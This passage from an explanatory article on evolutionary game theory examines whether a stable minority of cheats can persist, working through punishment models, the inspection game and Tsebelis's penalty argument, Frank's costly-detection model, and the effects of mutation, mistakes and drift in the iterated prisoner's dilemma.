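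This mixture passes the rarity test, but defectors are common in it. According to Wolff's formula, longer relationships reduce their share, though never below c/(b − c), where c is the cost of contributing and b is the total benefit to the other two players. With a benefit of 4 points and a cost of 1, at least a third of the population defects. Reducing the minimum to 5 per cent would require a benefit 21 times the cost.

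In this model, punishers can help conditional cooperators spread even if the punishers later die out. In the example, conditional cooperators cannot spread until they make up a sixth of the population, and punishers can get them past that point by making reluctant cooperators contribute. If mutation keeps a few punishers in the population, they also raise the level of cooperation. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, players contributed 60 per cent of the time in the first round and 53 per cent in later rounds, compared with 50 and 37.5 per cent without mutation. For intermediate values of w, weak mutation instead produced cycles, with short periods of cooperation between longer periods of defection.

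### Punishers with fixed neighbours

All these populations mix at random, which does not guarantee stable coexistence even when defectors can also punish. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* models punishing and non-punishing types of both cooperators and defectors. When the population mixes at random, one of these four types takes over and the others die out. Which type wins depends partly on the starting proportions.

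In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) placed the same four types on a square grid. Players contributed to a shared good with their neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who did better. Each type began on a quarter of the sites, scattered at random.

In one run, defectors spread first. Punishing cooperators and second-order free riders survived in separate clusters, with defectors between them. The two kinds of cooperator then had little direct contact, so their success depended on how well each held off the defectors. The punishers did this better and occupied the areas the second-order free riders lost. At the end of the run, a small fraction of defectors survived among a large majority of punishing cooperators.

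Defectors thus hurt punishers under random mixing, where each new group of defectors lowers punishers' payoffs below those of second-order free riders. On the grid, defectors help punishers take over by destroying the clusters of second-order free riders. Helbing and colleagues found that a low rate of mutation, which keeps producing defectors, could greatly speed up this takeover.

The surviving defectors resemble the minority in the popular claim. They are a distinct type, they are few, and most of the players around them cooperate and punish. They also persist without mutation. But they survive only if the penalty is large enough for punishers to survive and too small for punishers to eliminate them. If the penalty is larger, punishers take over completely.

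Within the range, the two types can coexist because their payoffs balance at the borders between clusters. If the penalty changes slightly, the clusters change size and shape, which changes how many neighbours of each type a player at the border has. This can restore the balance at a different share of defectors. Defectors can therefore persist at a low share on the grid, and that share depends on the penalty, the cost of punishing and the return on contributions.

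Helbing and colleagues also found conditions in which the surviving cheats were themselves punishers. These hypocrites contributed nothing but punished others who contributed nothing. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly and the penalty was moderate, the hypocrites and the punishing cooperators eliminated the ordinary defectors and then coexisted. The hypocrites lived off the punishing cooperators' contributions and helped them against other defectors. A higher penalty would have hurt the hypocrites too much, and a larger loss of payoff from punishing would have made it impossible for them to keep doing it.

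## What happens when detecting cheats is costly?

In the punishment models, players learn who has defected without lowering their own payoff. This is true even in Axelrod's norms game, where a defection could go unseen. If checking on others takes time or effort, it is worth doing only while there are cheats to catch. When cheats become rare, people stop checking, and cheating becomes advantageous again. This is probably the most intuitive argument for a lasting minority of cheats, and it doesn't require T, R, P and S to be ordered as they are in Chicken.

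### The inspection game

The standard model of this argument has two separate groups, such as passengers and ticket inspectors. A passenger either pays the fare or cheats, and an inspector either checks the passenger or doesn't. A passenger gains g by cheating and loses f if caught. An inspector loses c by checking and gains b by catching a cheat.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
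| --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger cheats | passenger g − f, inspector b − c | passenger g, inspector 0 |
| Passenger pays | passenger 0, inspector −c | passenger 0, inspector 0 |

Because the penalty f is larger than the gain g, and the reward b is larger than the cost c, no combination of fixed choices can last. If every passenger pays, inspectors have no reason to check. If inspectors don't check, passengers cheat, which makes checking worthwhile. Once inspectors check everyone, passengers go back to paying.

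If inspectors check a fraction y of passengers, a cheat earns g − yf on average, while an honest passenger earns 0. These payoffs are equal when y = g/f. If a fraction x of passengers cheat, an inspector earns xb − c per check on average, which is zero when x = c/b. So at equilibrium, inspectors check g/f of passengers, and c/b of passengers cheat.

Suppose an inspector loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 50 for each cheat caught. The equilibrium rate of cheating is 1/50, or 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the inspector loses half a point per inspection on average, and at 3 per cent gains half a point. If a passenger gains 2 points by cheating and loses 10 when caught, inspectors check 20 per cent of passengers at equilibrium.

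Plausible numbers give a low rate of cheating in this game, but it has little in common with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The two sides have different roles, nobody gains from mutual cooperation, and nobody needs to meet the same person twice. As in Chicken, the 2 per cent rate could come from a few people who always cheat or from everyone cheating one time in fifty.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

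The equilibrium rate of cheating does not depend on the penalty f. If f doubles from 10 points to 20, the equilibrium inspection rate halves from 20 to 10 per cent, and 2 per cent of passengers still cheat. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this the central claim of his work on crime. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) treated crime as a game between criminals and the police, whereas earlier economic work had treated it as one person's decision about a risk.

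The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavier penalties make crime less attractive. This is true if the chance of getting caught stays the same, but Tsebelis argued that the police also respond. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed part of the environment, like the weather.

In the example, doubling the penalty reduces cheating at first. Inspectors still check 20 per cent of passengers, so a cheat now loses 2 points on average, and fewer people cheat. Inspectors then catch too few cheats to cover their costs, so they check less and less often until cheating is worthwhile again.

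By the same reasoning, the way to reduce cheating is to make inspections cheaper or catches more rewarding. If a catch were worth 100 points instead of 50, only 1 per cent of passengers would cheat. However, *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) argued that higher rewards can increase cheating. This could happen, for example, if inspectors can commit to an inspection rate in advance. An inspector who cares only about the reward for catches would do best to announce a rate just under 20 per cent, so that everyone cheats and nearly every inspection finds a culprit.

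### Circling the equilibrium

It is easy to assume that the rate of cheating would settle at 2 per cent. Under the standard replicator dynamics for two populations, it doesn't. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the equations for both groups. If the two groups adjust at the same speed, and leaving out a constant that sets the overall pace, they are:

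- change in cheating: x(1 − x)(g − yf)
- change in inspection: y(1 − y)(bx − c)

Cheating spreads when the rate of inspection is below g/f, and inspection spreads when the rate of cheating is above c/b. Because each rate's direction depends only on the other rate, each keeps moving after it passes its own equilibrium value, and the population circles the equilibrium in a closed loop. A disturbance moves the population to a different loop, where it stays, so the mixed equilibrium is not stable.

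Suppose the population is exactly at equilibrium when the penalty doubles from 10 to 20 points. These equations give the following cycle:

| Stage | Passengers who cheat | Passengers checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty doubles | 2% | 20% |
| Cheating at its lowest | 0.4% | 10% |
| Inspection at its lowest | 2% | 4% |
| Cheating at its highest | 5.4% | 10% |
| Back to the start | 2% | 20% |

Officials would conclude that the heavier penalty had cut cheating by four-fifths if they checked the figures early, or that it had more than doubled cheating if they checked later. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that cheating averages exactly c/b over a full cycle, here 2 per cent, so Tsebelis's result still holds in the long run.

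The cycle also complicates the rarity test. When cheats make up 1 per cent of the population, they decline if many inspectors are checking and spread if few are. Rarity helps cheats only after a delay, once it has reduced the number of inspectors.

### Replies to Tsebelis

Some critics question the payoffs in Tsebelis's model. His result holds only if the value of catching a cheat doesn't depend on the penalty. If inspectors keep the fines, b equals f, so the equilibrium rate of cheating becomes c/f and doubling the fine halves it. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) separated the payoffs into their parts, reconstructed the game using empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

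Others question whether people behave as the equilibrium requires. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, the computer put them in new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and an inspector for each of them. Stealing gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. The penalty for being caught was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half, and the order varied between sessions. An inspection cost 5 points and a catch paid 10, so the equilibrium rate of theft was 50 per cent under both penalties.

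| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted theft | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted inspection | 83% | 20% |
| Observed inspection | below the prediction | above the prediction |
| Observed theft | above the prediction | below the prediction |

The heavier penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would expect, but by less than predicted. It reduced theft more than it reduced inspection. These results are consistent, because with a penalty of 25, stealing is profitable only if fewer than 20 per cent of thieves face a check, and inspectors were checking more often than that. Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap between prediction and behaviour to limited rationality, both in how people learn from experience and in how they decide.

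A simpler explanation may be that the fall in theft was temporary. Each penalty applied for only 15 rounds, and participants saw only the decisions of people in their own group. The replicator dynamics also predict a fall in theft soon after a penalty rises, before inspectors have fully responded. A much longer experiment could show whether the effect lasts. Field studies are also inconclusive. Rauhut and Junker cite some that find that punishment deters crime and others that find no effect.

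Ishikawa and Fontanari's own reply concerns population size. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful members of their own group. Half the citizens began as criminals, half the inspectors began by inspecting, and each inspection cost a quarter of the reward for catching a criminal. In a population this size, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies in each group. Crime almost always died out if the penalty was very large, because the loop then passes so close to zero crime that chance removes the last criminals. It also died out if the penalty was only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Criminals did best when the penalty was between these extremes.

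Penalties matter again in these simulations, but only because nobody ever tries a strategy that has disappeared. In a real population, somebody would eventually think of cheating again. The simulations also don't support a lasting minority of cheaters, since every run ends with either all citizens committing crimes or none. If inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens and crime starts below c/b, inspectors stop checking until inspection dies out, and every citizen ends up a criminal.

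### Frank's cooperators

The economist Robert Frank added the cost of checking to the prisoner's dilemma. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether people would want a conscience if they could choose their own tastes. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but people who know about the blushing have a reason to trust them. Frank expanded the idea in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that the book treats emotions as commitment devices. Guilt, for example, can stop someone from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it.

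Such a conscience helps its owner only if others can recognise it. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators would deal only with one another, and the defectors, left with their own kind, would die out. In reality, finding out whether someone is honest is costly, so cooperators don't investigate everyone, and some defectors get away with cheating them.

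For example, suppose people meet for single encounters with the standard payoffs, so a cooperator earns 3 points with another cooperator and 0 with a defector. A cooperator can give up k points to examine possible partners until it finds another cooperator, which leaves it with 3 − k. If it takes a partner at random instead, it earns 3(1 − x) on average, where x is the defectors' share of the population. Examining partners is therefore worthwhile when defectors make up more than k/3 of the population.

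If k is 0.06, the threshold is 2 per cent. The average payoffs on either side of it are:

| Defectors' share | Do cooperators examine partners? | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | no | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 3% | yes | 2.94 | 1.00 |

Below the threshold, cooperators are careless, so defectors can exploit them and spread. Above it, cooperators are careful, so defectors can interact only with one another and decline. Neither type can therefore take over. Selection is also strong here. Defectors at 1 per cent would increase by about two-thirds in one generation, compared with an increase of about 1 per cent in the 2 per cent snowdrift game.

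This model is probably the closest so far to the popular claim. The cheats are a distinct type, can be a small minority, and do better than cooperators when they are rare. The payoffs are also ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. But cooperators keep the cheats in check by avoiding them rather than by retaliating.

### How rare the cheats can become

The defectors' share in this example is k/(R − S). It is the same formula as c/b in the inspection game, since R − S is what a cooperator saves by avoiding a defector. The share depends entirely on how costly it is to examine a partner:

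| Cost of examining partners (k) | Defectors' share |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or more | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.06 | 2% |
| 0 | none |

If examining a partner costs more than 2 points, cooperators who do it end up with less than the 1 point that two defectors each get, so cooperation cannot survive. As the cost falls towards zero, the share of cheaters can too. For that share to be 2 per cent, an examination must cost no more than a fiftieth of what is at stake, which seems possible for a glance at someone's face before a large transaction but unlikely for a background check before a small one.

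When examination takes fewer points, cheats become rarer, but cooperators still examine often. At the 2 per cent threshold, cooperators earn 2.94 points whether or not they check. Defectors earn 4.92 when nobody checks and 1 when every cooperator does, so cooperators must check about half the time for both to average the same. The inspection game gives the same result, because a defector gains T − R, or 2 points, by cheating a cooperator and loses T − P, or 4 points, by failing to find a victim, so g/f is one-half.

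The example assumes that cooperators know roughly how common defectors are and respond at once. But rare defectors are hard to count. If 2 per cent of the population defects, a cooperator who deals with 100 random partners has a 13 per cent chance of meeting no defectors, and at 1 per cent the chance is 37 per cent. Cooperators with so little information would respond late, and the defectors' share could then swing up and down around the threshold, as it does in the inspection game.

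*Emotions as strategic signals* also criticizes the foundations of Frank's theory, calling his theoretical model confused, but accepts that he identified something real. It argues that emotions are social signals whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, rather than inner states that leak out, and that they help people coordinate when a game has several possible equilibria. If so, the cost of reading someone's trustworthiness would vary between cultures, and the share of cheats that this model predicts would vary with it.

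### Cheats who look honest

Frank's cooperators depend on signs that defectors cannot easily fake. If some defectors pass the examination and mix freely with the cooperators who have also passed, examining partners is less useful, so cooperators start doing it only when defectors are more common. With k still at 0.06, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 2.7 per cent if a quarter of defectors pass, and to 3.4 per cent if 40 per cent do.

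As defectors get better at mimicking cooperators, the share of cheats rises only from 2 to about 4 per cent until nearly half of defectors can pass the check. With slightly better mimicry, the equilibrium disappears and defectors take over the whole population. If every cooperator checks and a fraction m of defectors pass, a rare defector earns about 1 + 4m points, compared with a little over 2.9 for a cooperator. When m is above about 48 per cent, defectors therefore do better even against cooperators who check everyone.

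A cost of faking can prevent this. The deceivers in the earlier model of tactical deception faced such a cost. In this example, a defector who can always pass as a cooperator earns 5 points from a real one, minus the cost of the disguise. Faking is unprofitable if it costs more than about 2 points, which is roughly what a defector gains by cheating. An involuntary blush might meet this condition because few people can control it, but a friendly manner probably doesn't.

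Both abilities can also evolve. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between reading other people's intentions and disguising one's own. It cites Frank's argument that investment in scrutiny should rise with the harm that cheats do, and adds that investment in manipulation should rise with the gains from cheating. The share of cheats would hold steady only if both abilities kept improving without either gaining an advantage. Cheats would spread if manipulation pulled ahead, and would all but disappear if scrutiny took little enough effort and became accurate enough.

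### When partners meet again

Frank's argument is about encounters in which a cheat can profit before anyone responds. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can find out what a partner is like by playing one round, at the price of getting S once. When w is 0.9, retaliation by tit-for-tat players eliminates rare defectors even if nobody examines partners in advance, so the minority in Frank's model disappears. (Tit for tat might itself have a running cost, such as the effort of remembering who did what, but that mainly gives an advantage to players who always cooperate.)

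The minority of defectors returns if relationships are short, because retaliation then comes too late and choosing partners carefully matters again. When w is 0.2, the same calculation for tit-for-tat players who can examine partners gives a threshold of k/3.5, or 1.7 per cent when k is 0.06. Under the standard payoffs, costly scrutiny can preserve a minority of persistent defectors only when w is below 1/2, which means that relationships last fewer than two rounds on average.

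## Can mutation, mistakes and drift keep defectors present?

Defectors can persist even if they always earn less than the retaliators around them, as long as something keeps producing new defectors. They can also return if cooperators who don't retaliate replace the retaliators by chance. Both can happen in the basic iterated prisoner's dilemma, without costly punishment, costly detection or a different payoff ordering.

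### Defectors that mutation replaces

With w at 0.9, a rare defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14 points, while they earn 30 each. If points translate directly into offspring, selection removes 16/30, or 53.3 per cent, of the defectors in each generation. Suppose that 1 per cent of the tit-for-tat players' offspring become defectors. Gains and losses then balance when defectors make up 0.01/0.533, or about 1.9 per cent, of the population.

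| Retaliators' offspring who become defectors | Defectors' share at balance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 21% |
| more than 20% | 100% |

The share of defectors grows faster than the mutation rate because defectors do relatively better as they become more common. Above a mutation rate of 20 per cent, selection can't remove defectors as fast as mutation adds them, and they take over.

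Rarity gives defectors no advantage here, but their share still recovers from a disturbance. If someone removed every defector, defectors would make up 1 per cent of the next generation, 1.5 per cent of the one after and 1.7 per cent of the third. They score less than half as much as everyone else throughout this recovery, though a biologist who saw it might think that cheating is advantageous when it is rare.

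The balance also depends on how much of a player's total score comes from the game. If everyone gets another 270 points from other activities, a defector has 284 points to a retaliator's 300, and selection against defecting is ten times weaker. A mutation rate of 1 per cent then keeps defectors at about 25 per cent. Without those extra points, longer relationships can reduce the defectors' share from 1.9 per cent, but not below 1.5 per cent, because a defector always gets at least P in each round, which is a third of R under the standard payoffs.

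A mutation rate of one in a hundred would be extremely high for a single gene. But mutation can also stand for changes in learned behaviour, and it is easier to believe that one person in a hundred would try cheating. García and Traulsen (2012) note in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that mutation in models of cultural evolution usually represents errors in copying other people or deliberate experiments with something new.

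### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Mutation can also produce players who always cooperate, and their share can drift as long as nobody defects. If their share is z, a new defector earns 14 points from each retaliator and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, for an average of 14 + 36z. Defectors can invade when this average exceeds the 30 points the other players earn, which requires z to be above 16/36, or about 44 per cent.

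A single unconditional cooperator rarely leaves that many descendants by luck alone. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about one in 440. But it will happen given enough mutants and time.

The defectors who then invade may not take over. Starting with 60 per cent unconditional cooperators and 1 per cent defectors, the replicator dynamics give:

| Generation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat |
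| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| 15 | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| 25 | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| 35 | 8% | 23% | 70% |
| 45 | 0.5% | 23% | 77% |

The defectors decline as they run out of victims, much as HARRINGTON did in Axelrod's simulation. They cannot invade again until drift makes unconditional cooperators common. But if unconditional cooperators start at 90 per cent of the population, with only 9 per cent playing tit for tat, defectors reach 93 per cent within 14 generations. By then tit for tat has fallen below the one in seventeen it needs to recover, and defectors take over completely.

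### Cycles in finite populations

In an infinitely large population, retaliators can spread among defectors only if they start above the one in seventeen calculated earlier, which *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* calls an invasion barrier. In a population of 100, that is only about six individuals, and a lone retaliator's descendants can sometimes reach that number by luck.

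Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled a finite population in which mutation keeps supplying three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat. The population cycled from always defect to tit for tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. The stages could differ so much in length that, averaged over time, the population was almost entirely tit for tat, even though universal defection is the only state in which any player who changes strategy does worse.

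The running example shows where the time goes. Suppose a population has 100 members, one of whom dies and is replaced at each step, with parents chosen in proportion to their points. Mutations are very rare and equally likely to produce either of the other two strategies. A single retaliator among defectors has a 4.2 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent if the strategies earned the same. An unconditional cooperator among retaliators has exactly that 1 per cent chance, while a defector among unconditional cooperators has a 41 per cent chance. The population therefore leaves tit for tat slowly and always cooperate quickly. The balance between tit for tat and always defect depends on population size:

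| Population size | Time as always defect | Time as tit for tat | Time as always cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

In larger populations, a lone retaliator's descendants must become far more numerous before selection stops acting against them, so the population takes much longer to escape defection. García and Traulsen add that a finite population spends most of its time at tit for tat only if the continuation probability is high enough.

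The population almost always consists entirely of one type, and the 19 per cent in the table is the share of time that type is "always defect", not the share of defectors in a mixed population. In a survey of many separate populations of this kind, most would have nearly universal cooperation and the rest would have almost none.

### When retaliation has a running cost

Imhof and colleagues deducted a small amount from tit for tat's payoff for the effort of remembering, but deducted nothing from the two unconditional strategies. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* examines the effect in an infinitely large population playing infinitely long games. Without mutation, any such deduction leads to universal defection. Unconditional cooperators earn more than retaliators when nobody defects, so they spread by selection instead of drift. Defectors then exploit them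 and take over, and retaliators can't return because they earn less than the defectors around them.

Mutation changes this result. The paper considers all six ways one of the three strategies could mutate into another and finds that each can produce stable cycles. The outcome depends on the mutation rate and the cost.

Some combinations produce a steady mixture instead. Suppose 1 per cent of tit-for-tat players' offspring always cooperate, there are no other mutations, and tit for tat costs 0.001 points a round. Solving the paper's equations gives a stable mixture:

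| Strategy | Share | Points per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 6% | 2.85 |
| Always cooperate | 46% | 2.82 |
| Tit for tat | 48% | 2.88 |

In this mixture, mutation replenishes the unconditional cooperators that defectors exploit, not the defectors themselves. There are enough of these cooperators for the defectors to earn exactly the population average. The exploiters in Axelrod's simulation died out because they had no such supply.

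If half the defectors vanished, the rest would at first earn less than average, and would start spreading again only once unconditional cooperators had become more common. Doubling the cost to 0.002 points is enough to turn the mixture into a permanent cycle. Universal defection remains stable at either cost, so a population that starts with too many defectors never reaches the mixture.

### When players make mistakes

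A mutation changes a player's strategy, while a mistake changes a single move. Mistakes can make cheating look common in a population without cheaters. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong, two tit-for-tat players with w at 0.9 defect on 8.5 per cent of their moves, because each accident sets off a series of retaliations. With w at 0.99 they defect on 34 per cent, and in endless games the share approaches half.

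These feuds also let always cooperate spread among tit-for-tat players without relying on luck. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated what each strategy earns in infinitely long games with occasional mistakes. Under the standard payoffs, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round with each other, while a player among them who always cooperates averages 2.96 with a 1 per cent error rate.

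When always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat compete in a large population with rare mutations, the population spends almost all its time at always defect, the opposite of the 2005 result. Mistakes also make it harder to escape defection. When a defector cooperates by accident, a tit for tat player cooperates in response and gets exploited, so a lone tit for tat player does slightly worse than the defectors. Its chance of taking over shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

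Adding win-stay, lose-shift can restore cooperation. Two players who use it return to cooperation soon after a mistake. They also exploit unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects by accident and gets away with it carries on defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't drift in and open the way to defectors. Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run shares for a population of 10,000 playing a donation game in which cooperating costs 1 point:

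| Benefit of cooperation | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 3.4 per cent at a benefit of 2.5 is again the share of time that the whole population spends playing always defect, not the size of a small minority of defectors.

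Tit for tat is almost absent when cooperation prevails, yet it makes cooperation easier to reach. In large populations, win-stay, lose-shift prevails if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Without tit for tat to break up populations of defectors, the benefit must be at least three times the cost.

Win-stay, lose-shift would not protect a population from defectors under Axelrod's payoffs with w at 0.9. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates every other round, so the defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1, for an expected total of 31.1. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift expect 30 each, so defectors can invade. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found more cooperation when players moved simultaneously than when they took turns.

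Fixed neighbours can let defectors last longer. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* (Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau, 2022), players occupied a 128-by-128 grid. Each played 2,000-move games with its eight neighbours and then adopted the most successful strategy nearby. Without mistakes, tit for tat soon dominated. With mistakes, some runs settled into fixed patterns in which defectors survived near tit-for-tat players by exploiting groups of unconditional cooperators. Other runs cycled. Both the fixed patterns and the cycles disappeared when players met opponents from all over the grid.

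Mutations in that model changed how often a player made mistakes, not which strategy it used. Above a certain mutation rate, cooperative strategies took over most of the grid. The model is therefore not evidence that mutation keeps defectors present by creating new ones.

### Can any strategy be stable?

Axelrod and Hamilton's proof allows for invaders that earn as much as tit for tat. Boyd and Lorberbaum argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that the possibility of such invaders prevents any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, from being evolutionarily stable, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

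When everyone plays tit-for-tat, no one defects, so selection doesn't act on how players would respond to a defection. A variant that responds differently earns the same payoff and can spread by drift. If a third strategy then appears and defects, the variant may do better than tit-for-tat.

Tit for two tats is one such variant. The third strategy could be suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. With w at 0.9 and no mistakes, the expected totals are:

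| Player | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

When a suspicious player defects on the first move, tit for tat retaliates and the two keep punishing each other, while tit for two tats lets the defection pass and cooperates from then on. A few suspicious players are therefore enough to give tit for two tats an advantage over tit for tat, as long as mutation keeps supplying them.

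Once tit for two tats is common, suspicious players can persist without mutation. When w is 0.9, a suspicious player earns 32 points against tit for two tats, while two players using tit for two tats earn 30 each. Two suspicious players earn only 10 each, so the totals have the payoff order of Chicken. The coexistence rule gives a stable mixture with two suspicious players in nineteen, or 10.5 per cent. If w rises to 0.98, their share falls to 2 per cent. Unlike the alternating players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, this minority stays small in any long relationship. Tit for tat can't invade the mixture when w is 0.9.

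This apparently strong support for the popular claim depends on a short list of strategies. A player who defects in every odd round earns 40.5 points against tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two consecutive defections. Such players would quickly invade, just as TESTER exploited tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament. The suspicious players are also very mild cheaters, who defect once and then cooperate with anyone who does not retaliate.

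*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that mistakes can restore stability in Boyd and Lorberbaum's sense. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, but it must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only a mistake could produce. Mistakes make all of these sequences occur sooner or later, so a variant that responds badly to any of them loses points and can't spread by neutral drift.

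The strategy "always defect" meets this condition, and so does a modified version of tit for tat. Ordinary tit for tat does not, because its users would do better to stop retaliating after an accidental defection. In one modified version, a player who defects by mistake does not answer the other player's retaliation.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "stable" means. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) use an intermediate standard, neutral stability, under which rare newcomers may do as well as the established strategy but not better. They credit Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak with showing that infinitely many strategies in the repeated game meet this standard. Tit for tat can therefore resist every direct invasion, as Axelrod argued, without being evolutionarily stable, as Boyd and Lorberbaum argued.

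Neutral stability doesn't protect a strategy permanently. A harmless newcomer can spread by drift and allow a second strategy to invade that couldn't have done so alone, as always cooperate does for always defect. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. They had earlier proved that if players make no mistakes and relationships last long enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to some indirect invasion, however sophisticated its strategies.

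Drift can also end universal defection. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit for tat behaves just like always defect, so it can drift in. When w is 0.9 and suspicious tit for tat exceeds about 10 per cent of the population, a strategy that cooperates twice before copying the other player can invade. This strategy loses points to the players who always defect, but its second cooperative move starts lasting cooperation with the suspicious players.

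García and van Veelen checked the theory with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, in which every player initially defected. Mutation could produce strategies of any length, and w was 0.75. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly.

However, their method of analysis could easily miss a small stable minority. It treats a population as having a single strategy whenever at least 90 per cent of players use it, so that short-lived mutants don't count as changes. García and van Veelen acknowledge that this hides any equilibrium in which one strategy has a share below 10 per cent. The simulations are good evidence for cycles, but they can't rule out that cheaters persist as 2 or 5 per cent of players between collapses.

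### Which mutations are possible?

If populations keep moving between cooperation and defection, the long-run amount of defection depends on which mutants appear. García and Traulsen tested this with the eight strategies defined by how they open and how they respond to cooperation and to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit for tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions, and the strategy "always defect" was the most common only under very strong selection.

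In the second version of the model, a mutation could change only one of the three instructions at a time, so always defect could no longer turn directly into tit for tat, which differs from it in both its opening move and its response to cooperation. In this version, always defect overtook tit for tat at a much lower intensity of selection, and cooperation became less common. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and the effect remained even when mutations were rare.

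The choice of strategies can bias the result in a similar way. If the only options are always cooperate, tit for tat and always defect, two of the three cooperate fully with their own kind, so a population that changed strategy purely at random would be cooperative two-thirds of the time. García and Traulsen, in their 2025 article on choosing strategies for such models, include an unbiased set of strategies in their first principle. By that standard, the 80 per cent of the time that the 100-player example spends at tit for tat partly reflects which strategies were included.

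### Individuals who cannot cooperate

Some individuals fail to return help because they are too young, ill or weak. This failure is not inherited, so selection can't remove it, and each generation contains new involuntary defectors. Lotem, Fishman and Stone, and later Sherratt and Roberts, studied how these defectors affect the evolution of reciprocity.

Suppose 5 per cent of the population can't cooperate. With w at 0.9, tit for tat earns 9 points from such a partner, while always cooperate earns nothing. Tit for tat therefore averages 0.45 points more than always cooperate, however common either strategy is. It keeps its advantage as long as running it reduces its score by less than 0.45 points over a whole relationship.

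The difference is small but can stop drift in a large population. Among 1,000 individuals able to cooperate, the chance that one unconditional cooperator's descendants become common enough for defectors to invade falls from about one in 440 to roughly one in 60,000. In a population of 100, the same advantage barely matters because chance outweighs such weak selection.

Involuntary defectors thus help to keep out inherited defection. A capable individual who always defects averages 13.8 points in this population, compared with 29 for a retaliator. Most members cooperate and retaliate, but a steady 5 per cent take help without returning it because they are incapacitated. Their offspring would be no more likely than anyone else's to defect.

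Mutants that defect voluntarily can also help retaliation survive, because tit for tat does better against them than always cooperate does. When defectors are at the 1.9 per cent balance calculated earlier, tit for tat's advantage is about 0.17 points. By persisting, the defectors help prevent the drift towards always cooperate that would let them take over.

McNamara and colleagues showed that variation can also sustain cooperation when players know which round will be the last. Suppose each player plans to cooperate until a certain round and then defect, or to defect sooner if the other player does. Under the standard payoffs, defecting one round earlier than planned gains 2 points against a partner with the same plan, but loses 2 points against a partner who planned to cooperate for longer. If everyone has the same plan, defecting slightly earlier always scores higher, so cooperation unravels.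 If mutation keeps enough long-lasting cooperators in the population, defecting earlier is no longer an advantage and the unravelling stops.

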